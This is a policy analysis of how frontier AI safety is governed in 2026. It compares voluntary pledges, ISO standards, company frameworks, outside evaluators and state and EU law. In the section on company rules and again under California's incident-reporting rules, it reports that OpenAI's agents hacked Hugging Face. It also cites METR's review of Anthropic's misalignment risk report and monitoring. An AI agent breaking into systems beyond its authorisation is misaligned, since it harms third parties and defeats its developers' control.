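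The plan has few details so far. When an MP asked which aspects of AI security Britain would put first, the Foreign Office replied that it would share its priorities after the G20 summit in Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the main difficulty is that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

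China's ambassador asked the Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The United States refused any new global structure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Hürriyet Daily News reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI.

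This refusal is less damaging to technical standards than it looks. ISO is not a regulator, and an American body runs the secretariat of its AI committee. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the US also reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents around the same time. Washington might therefore accept a common test for dangerous capabilities. It would be much harder to persuade Washington to accept Amodei's proposal that states verify one another's commitments, but without some kind of verification Alder can't know whether Birch has waited.

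### The Dumfries House Principles and the problem of too many pledges

New shared texts keep appearing, which is awkward if they are supposed to replace many rulebooks with one. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together American and European leaders, published the newest, the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, on 4 December 2026. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland and the confidential discussions that followed.

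The ten principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", for humans always to stay in control, and for people to share the benefits and burdens fairly, according to ABC News. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that they describe prudence at the frontier as common sense. Few, if any, AI companies would disagree with any of this.

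It is unclear who has agreed to the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only that participants from these companies and others contributed. George Osborne of OpenAI "welcomed" the principles, as the G7 leaders did the Hiroshima code. The foundation states that it did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system.

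This is at least the fifth shared text for Anthropic in less than three years. Each one adds to what people have to read to find out what the company owes the public, and may not make the answer any clearer.

Defenders of shared standards can answer that broad principles usually come first and technical detail follows. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, took this view of the Dumfries House text. He said it was up to engineers to put the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and by testing and monitoring systems as they change. There is also some evidence that the texts are converging. For example, the OECD's new questionnaire uses the Seoul wording on thresholds. So far, though, there is more agreement about which questions to ask than about how to answer them.

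The White House accord now has some deadlines. LaCasse reports that the administration's AI task force expects the companies to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations by 31 December 2026, and to have internal controls and independent compliance committees in place a month later. Nobody has explained what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

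## The case for companies setting their own safety rules

The six signatories of the White House accord declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). President Trump said the same day that AI firms should police themselves. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

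Companies have obvious reasons to like setting their own safety rules, but there is also a serious argument for it. Nobody yet knows what a good rule for a frontier model looks like. Until someone does, the people who build the models may write better rules than a committee would, and correct them sooner.

### Developers know their models first

A developer can watch a model's abilities change during training, months before anyone outside can use it. The developer also has the training data, the test logs and the staff who built the safeguards. An outsider who wants to write a rule for that model mostly has to wait for the developer to describe it. Duball reports that Trump made a similar point when he told reporters that the models are very complex and that it is hard to bring someone in to examine them.

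A company knows its own model, so it can write a rule about a specific ability. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk describes one kind of help, and OpenAI can design a test for it. Neither the Hiroshima code nor ISO/IEC 42001 contains any threshold. A text that has to suit a bank, a school and a frontier laboratory can do little more than call for each of them to choose its own thresholds.

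Companies disagree about which risks need a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to other policies. Five months later Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Because they set their own rules, the two companies could try different approaches. A standards committee would have had to settle the disagreement before publishing anything, or leave the subject out.

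However, a company may know about a danger and still not act on it. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI already had the inside knowledge that this argument relies on, and an outside rule requiring those checks might have made it act on that knowledge.

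### Revising a rule in weeks

Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. By contrast, Anthropic published four versions of its safety framework between February and May 2026.

Being able to change a rule quickly matters most when a test stops working. If a company's rule relies on a set of biology questions and new models answer them all correctly, the test can no longer distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The company can write a harder test and change its rule the same month. A standard that specified the old questions would keep requiring a useless test until the committee redrafted the standard and voted on it.

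### Learning from several frameworks at once

Different companies can also try different methods and copy whichever works. A small calculation shows how much this helps, and where it doesn't. Suppose four developers each need a method for detecting a dangerous ability, and any given method has a 40% chance of working. They can all use the same method, or each can choose its own, with each method's success independent of the others.

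| Outcome | One shared method | Four separate methods |
|---|---|---|
| All four developers detect the danger | 40% | 3% |
| At least one detects it | 40% | 87% |
| None detects it | 60% | 13% |

With separate methods, very probably at least one developer has found a method that works, and the other three can then adopt it. But almost certainly (97%) at least one developer is using a method that fails. That may be acceptable for the sake of learning if mistakes are easy to correct, as when a chatbot gives clumsy answers. If one bad release could cause a catastrophe, the first row of the table matters most, and the shared method does far better on that measure. The argument from learning is therefore weakest for catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of safety frameworks.

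Safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve in a little over two years, so companies have learned from one another in some ways. But to learn which methods fail, they have to disclose their failures publicly. The first Hiroshima reports rarely included error rates or test results, which suggests that most companies are reluctant to do so.

### The Oxford argument for leaving the frontier to faster bodies

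Roberts and Ziosi have done the most detailed research behind the argument about speed, though their conclusion doesn't entirely suit companies. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who write standards at bodies such as ISO, people at competing organisations, and people in government and business who have to use the standards. They chose this range because people who make standards have an interest in making more of them. One interviewee said that some standards-makers see everything as "a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

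The paper's test case is fairness in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Researchers already had decent ways to measure fairness in simpler systems. If a program selects job applicants for interviews, an auditor can count how many men and women it picks and compare the figures with a baseline. But a language model produces text for many purposes, so there is often no single outcome to count. Any bias in the model also carries over into the products that other companies build on it. ISO and IEC published a specification on unwanted bias in 2024, but it isn't specifically about language models.

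#### What the interviewees complained about

The interviewees thought well of the standards bodies' reputation and procedures, but described four problems.

Companies have little reason to adopt a standard meant to reduce harm to other people, so they usually need pressure from the law, their customers or the public. Railways, by contrast, adopt a common gauge because their trains can't otherwise run on each other's tracks. Interviewees named ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception to generally low adoption. They also worried that a certificate for a particular model could soon lose its value because the model keeps changing, so certifying the organisation may make more sense.

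Standards committees also struggle with disputes about values, because they are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds. American employers use the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which hiring may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. An interviewee pointed out that applying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

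Complaints about participation weaken the claim that ISO gives everyone a say. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but members from poorer countries often abstain because they lack the people to follow the work. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another compared experts whom large technology companies pay generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who can barely manage five. Some of those companies place experts on several national committees, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote, though OpenAI was largely absent.

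Finally, standards bodies work slowly. Even their fast-track procedures are slow compared with AI development, and they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved. Attempts to include more people have also slowed the work, because new members join late and reopen questions that the committee had nearly settled.

#### Dividing the work

One of three responses Roberts and Ziosi consider is to let newer organisations replace the old ones, as happened with the internet, where ISO's efforts lost out to the Internet Engineering Task Force. They reject this for AI because internet standards connect machines, which gave companies a strong incentive to cooperate. Safety standards don't offer the same incentive, and ISO already has links to governments and a certification system that can put some pressure on companies.

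Another response is for ISO to speed up. Roberts and Ziosi think this would weaken the careful search for consensus that gives an ISO standard its authority, and would still leave ISO slower than its new competitors.

They prefer that standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" work, meaning well-understood problems and general management processes that an auditor can certify, while faster organisations handle "leading-edge" technical work, such as methods for testing the newest models. A standard for shipping containers only needs to give the dimensions and required performance, but if an AI standard requires a company to test its models, someone still has to specify the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, already publishes benchmarks that could serve as these tests, and its formal link to the ISO and IEC committee would help to keep the benchmarks and standards consistent. Government AI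 safety institutes also develop tests, but their links to the committee appeared weak.

This fits ISO/IEC 42001 rather well, since the standard covers management and leaves the choice of tests to the company. But this supports company rules only up to a point, because the faster organisations that Roberts and Ziosi have in mind are consortia and government institutes, not individual firms. Their point about incentives even counts against firms acting alone, because a company with little reason to adopt someone else's strict safety standard also has little reason to write its own.

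They also chose fairness as an illustration and didn't mean it to stand for every AI risk. Disputes over values would matter less for biological weapons, because hardly any government wants a chatbot to help people make them, but the problem of speed would probably be worse.

AI companies may soon create one of these faster organisations. In September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, but American stockbrokers generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. A testing body without those powers would be more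 like MLCommons, but having them would make it very different from companies setting their own rules.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

The White House accord combines a shared text with company rules. It fills two pages, one of them taken up by signatures, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company commits to four layers of control:

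1. It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. It will give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
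3. It will have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. It will appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that problems get fixed.

Listed companies organise their financial controls in a similar way. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

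The accord goes further than the texts discussed so far in two ways. It covers models in training, which a company can leave out of the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It also calls for an outside assessment, which a company doesn't need in order to file a Hiroshima report.

But the signatories did not agree on any risk threshold or any condition for holding back a model. The outside assessor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. A company could keep all four commitments and still release a model that its competitors would consider far too dangerous.

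The accord, which Zuckerberg called "a start", has no enforcement mechanism. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called this path towards self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" but wrote that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Cato is usually hostile to regulation, so these gaps are probably real.

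#### The deadlines

The September text contained no dates. The White House published some after the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
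| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The year-end plans must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Each company must also publish a process for controls that keep its models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.

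These deadlines are easier to meet than they sound. A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" they are supposed to monitor.

The minimum internal standards are the most revealing item because each company writes its own. All six companies could meet the 31 January deadline with quite different standards. They must announce their roadmaps but only need to have the standards in place, so outsiders may not be able to compare the standards.

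A defender of company rules could reply that having six imperfect minimums in January is better than waiting until 2029 for one good standard. The companies will have internal standards about four months after signing the accord, whereas an ISO standard takes at least 18 months. They can also compare their standards through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. Faisal reports that the task force will now deal with the companies through this group. But the argument holds only if the minimums become stricter and more alike over time, which the timetable doesn't require.

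### Who counts as an independent assessor

The outside audit is the accord's most demanding commitment because it brings in someone who can disagree with the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits that differ greatly in rigour.

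Desai warns that a certificate with a narrow scope can mislead customers, as Larkfield's could in the earlier example. She adds that an assessor that helped design the controls is assessing its own work.

To prevent this, Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and an independent check on the quality of the assessments. Reports should also state what the assessor left out. She thinks a good assessment needs two kinds of expertise that few people combine. Technical evaluators understand how a model behaves and how someone might attack it, while auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence.

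Desai discloses that Schellman, which audited Anthropic for ISO/IEC 42001, sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules about who may do this work would probably bring it business. Her objection is still sound, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks companies can manage without shared standards. The accord lets companies write their own safety rules, but outsiders can't trust the audits unless auditors follow some common rule. Accreditation bodies have such a rule for ISO/IEC 42001, though it came nineteen months late.

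Private organisations may be able to fill the gap faster. Desai points to a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC. The service combines an established type of security audit with technical tests of AI agents. Assessors repeat these tests every quarter, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally returns once a year.

### When a company weakens its own rules

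A company that can tighten a rule in weeks can loosen it just as fast, and it will be most tempted to do so when a competitor is about to get ahead. The three best-known frameworks have openly allowed for loosening rules in that situation.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

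Google took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company used them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

Anthropic's version from May 2025 also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic publicly acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went further by separating the measures Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did from a stricter set that it recommended to the industry. Earlier versions had promised to pause training if the required safeguards were not ready, but version 3.0 no longer included a pause among the measures Anthropic would take whatever its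 rivals did.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one firm's restraint may achieve little if its rivals don't share it, as with Alder and Birch. A company that would abandon its promise then ought to say so in advance. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the other developer on safety also prevents the simplest kind of downward spiral, because two companies bound by that clause can't keep undercutting each other.

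The clause offers much less protection against a third company that has no framework at all, because OpenAI would only have to do slightly better than the least careful developer with a comparable model. For example, Mistral had no published framework as of June 2026. If OpenAI decided, by its own assessment, that Mistral's Large 4 had reached OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, it could consider lowering its own safeguards in that area.

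ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't solve this problem either, because a certified company can loosen its risk criteria without telling the public, although its auditor may notice at the next visit. When Anthropic rewrites its framework, anyone can compare the old and new versions, and many people complain about the changes.

### Outside evaluators who see more than an ISO auditor

Defenders of company rules can also answer that outsiders now examine the biggest developers much more closely. On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developer did not intend). METR examined whether Anthropic's conclusion was right, whereas an ISO auditor would check whether Anthropic had a process for assessing this risk and followed it.

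METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

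This result is much more useful than a certificate. Customers can't learn from Anthropic's certificate that the low risk depends mainly on the models' limits, and so may not last as the models improve. METR could reach that conclusion because Anthropic had made a specific claim about its own models and let outsiders see some of the evidence.

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

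The White House accord allows signatories to use an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI may already have the outside assessors they need by 31 December. The other four signatories could meet the same deadline by hiring someone with far less access than those assessors have.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks, which somewhat overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and their regulator can order the bank to change. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, and if they find something alarming, they can publish it but can't make the company act.

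## The case for binding law, and what the law already enforces

A company can drop its own safety framework, the Hiroshima code or an ISO certificate, and no outside evaluator or auditor can fine it or stop a release. People who want binding law consider this decisive, because voluntary commitments are weakest when keeping them would cost the most money.

### Who wants binding law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that set out the argument for binding law. Lawmakers accepted that the major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Mistral's record supports that finding, since it promised a framework at Seoul, had not published one two years later, and faced no penalty.

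Some people inside the industry agree. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In a passage that the California State Assembly quoted in its analysis of an earlier bill, they warned that companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. The White House accord relies on structures of this kind, such as internal teams and board committees.

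OpenAI's management now also supports legislation, at least in general terms. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal rules, says that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI also wants a single federal law to replace several state ones, so federal legislation would serve its interests as well as its principles.

### Why a law may still need a standard

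Defenders of shared standards argue that a law needs a technical text to define words like "adequately". If a statute ordered AI developers to protect their model weights "adequately", one laboratory might encrypt the weights and limit access to ten people, while another relied on passwords. Both would call their protection adequate, and a judge may have to decide years later, probably after a theft, whether it was.

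They have a point. Four years after Congress passed the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's blueprint.

Law and standards can work together, with the law setting the penalties and the standard providing the detailed requirements. But whoever drafts the standard then writes part of the law, and delays in the standard may also delay the law.

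### Europe: a law that leaves the details to standards

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. A text acquires that status in stages:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard.
2. They draft it, and their national members vote on it.
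3. The Commission checks the text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers.

The standard stays voluntary. A company may comply with the law in some other way, but it then has to prove that its way is good enough. If the company follows the standard, a regulator who doubts its compliance has to prove that it falls short.

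CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 did not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because a standard must also be cited in the Official Journal. The standard's content is also a problem, since it lets a firm set its own risk criteria, whereas the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the firm's objectives. CEN and CENELEC therefore drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management requirements.

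The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards fell badly behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules, with a latest start date of December 2027 for uses such as hiring. *The EU AI Act’s draft Code of Practice on marking and labelling*, a note by the law firm Kennedys on an EU code about AI-generated content, still described harmonised standards as absent in 2026. The firm expected many organisations to treat the code as their benchmark instead.

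#### The code for general-purpose models

A code also fills the gap for general-purpose AI, which includes all frontier models. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that nearly 1,000 participants helped develop it. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states, approved it in summer 2025 as meeting the Act's requirements, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

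Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, as it does to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Meta has given up the easiest way to show compliance, so it must persuade the Commission with other evidence. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright, the two chapters it did not sign. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, impose nothing on a company that does not join them.

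The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. According to Hill, it could start in August 2026 with new models, but it has to wait until August 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Extensive legal powers do not guarantee fines. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a study from the European think tank interface, concludes that the code's effect depends on political will and enforcement capacity. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, called for "real consequences for non-compliance", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He and several colleagues also alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed some public transparency and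 weakened the risk assessment provisions.

An EU code has been strengthened before. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, critics faulted the EU's 2018 code on disinformation because nobody could enforce it. A tougher version followed in 2022, and the Digital Services Act then gave such codes a formal role in regulating online platforms. A voluntary code can be a step towards law, but in that case it took years and a new statute.

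#### What a Hiroshima report is worth under EU law

The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU code in June 2026. The OECD published the results in a post that does not necessarily reflect its own views. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the EU text. About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partially.

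Complying with EU law also helps with Hiroshima reporting more than the reverse. A company can reuse evidence it gathered for the EU in a Hiroshima report, which saves work and makes some of its practices public. The post does not promise that a Hiroshima report will satisfy the AI Office, and it could not, because a company can truthfully answer a Hiroshima question by ticking "not currently implemented". An EU regulator would be unlikely to accept that answer where the law requires the practice.

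### California: a law that holds a company to its own words

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires each company to follow its own framework, so the state has mostly avoided having to define "adequate".

The main duties fall on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

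- write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk
- describe in it how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights
- describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices"
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification
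- summarise its risk assessments, and the extent of any outside evaluation, when it releases a new model.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

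#### How a standard becomes enforceable

A developer has to describe its approach to standards but doesn't have to adopt any. It could probably comply by explaining that it has considered ISO/IEC 42001 and uses only parts of it.

The legal position changes once a company makes a firm promise. If a large developer writes in its framework that it will keep its model-training work certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and then lets the certificate lapse, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue. The same promise in a company blog post would be a much weaker basis for a case.

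The Act also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban isn't limited to documents the Act requires, so on a plain reading it also covers answers in a Hiroshima report. The OECD can only remove a company from a web page for a false answer, but California may be able to fine the company. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

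A law that punishes companies for breaking their safety commitments also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A lawyer would much rather defend xAI's thresholds, which the company "may utilize", than a flat commitment to halt training. The Act also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, so Anthropic could still have dropped its unconditional pause.

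#### The size of the fine

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would risk up to $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, for each violation in California, compared with up to $600 million, or 3%, in Europe.

In the example of Alder and Birch, each firm needed to expect a loss of more than 1 unit, in a market worth 10, before waiting became its better choice. If the market is worth $1 billion, 1 unit is $100 million. California would have to prove more than a hundred violations to impose a loss that large. A European fine of $600 million would be enough even if the firm saw only a one-in-five chance of paying it, because the expected loss would be $120 million. Publicity, lost customers and trial costs would add to California's fine, and they may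 well matter more than the fine to a company that sells to cautious businesses.

#### The hack that the reporting rules missed

Under the Act, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury or meets the Act's definition of a catastrophe. Late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the Act, called the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill in 2024.

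The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, as part of a formal investigation that began in August. The duty to comply with a published framework may matter more here than the reporting rule, because it applies even if no one is hurt. If OpenAI's framework promised the security checks that the company reportedly skipped, the Attorney General would have a case. It is far from clear that the framework did promise them, and one with fewer promises would have left less to investigate.

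*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends California's general approach. It argues that early rules may entrench bad policies, while delay leaves people exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own practices, but makes them disclose evidence that public bodies can check. The report also lists what is missing, including a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. The contributors know the subject well, but not all are outsiders, since some have joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the companies' reports since contributing.

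*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, reaches a similar view. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the final version borrows California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and much of its language on frameworks. It is stricter in some places:

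- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including extra reporting duties.
- Large developers must register with that office and disclose anyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held company.

The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Two states have now cut their maximum fines for a first offence by 90% before enforcing anything.

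In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require yearly outside audits of large developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

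The Illinois audit clause relies on standards outside the law itself. It requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but auditors of frontier AI mostly have not. The profession has until 2028 to develop some, or courts will have to decide what is generally accepted. The law partly settles the argument about independence by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must also publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days, which is more than a company with an ISO certificate has to publish.

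Colorado tried to reward companies that follow a standard. The state's act on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, as passed in 2024, gave a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation and was also following ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI risk framework or a comparable text. A certificate alone would therefore not have been enough. In 2025 legislators postponed the act's start to the end of June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it, so the 2024 wording shows how such a defence can work but may not match what Colorado now offers.

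### False claims and broken contracts

Some older laws apply to AI companies without mentioning AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A company doesn't have to join the Hiroshima process or seek a certificate, but it can't falsely claim to have done so.

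The closest precedent is in data protection. Under schemes such as the EU–US Privacy Shield, American companies could volunteer to follow European privacy principles. The FTC brought cases against dozens that claimed to take part when they had never joined or had let their membership lapse. An AI company that displayed an expired ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be in much the same position. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it.

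The more specific a company's claim, the greater its legal risk. Anyone can check a claim of certification against the certificate's number, scope and expiry date. If Larkfield, the invented laboratory from earlier, advertised its models as certified when the certificate covered only its API business, a regulator could compare the advertisement with the certificate. Saying "Our practices align with the Hiroshima code" is far safer for the company, because the code is worded so loosely that hardly any practice clearly falls outside it.

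Contracts can enforce a standard in cases where regulators can't. If a bank's contract requires Larkfield to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and Larkfield loses it, the bank may be able to cancel or claim damages without proving that anyone was misled. Sigman reports that Microsoft demands the certificate from some suppliers, which suggests that companies already face this kind of pressure. But the bank's contract needs to specify what the certificate must cover, or Larkfield could comply by keeping one for a single small department. A contract also normally protects only the people who signed it, so someone harmed by a stolen Larkfield model couldn't sue over the bank's clause.

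### The 2026 lawsuits

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026) and have a judge stop the companies from deploying new ones (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

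The nonprofits' lawsuit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. When the site reported on the case the next day, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

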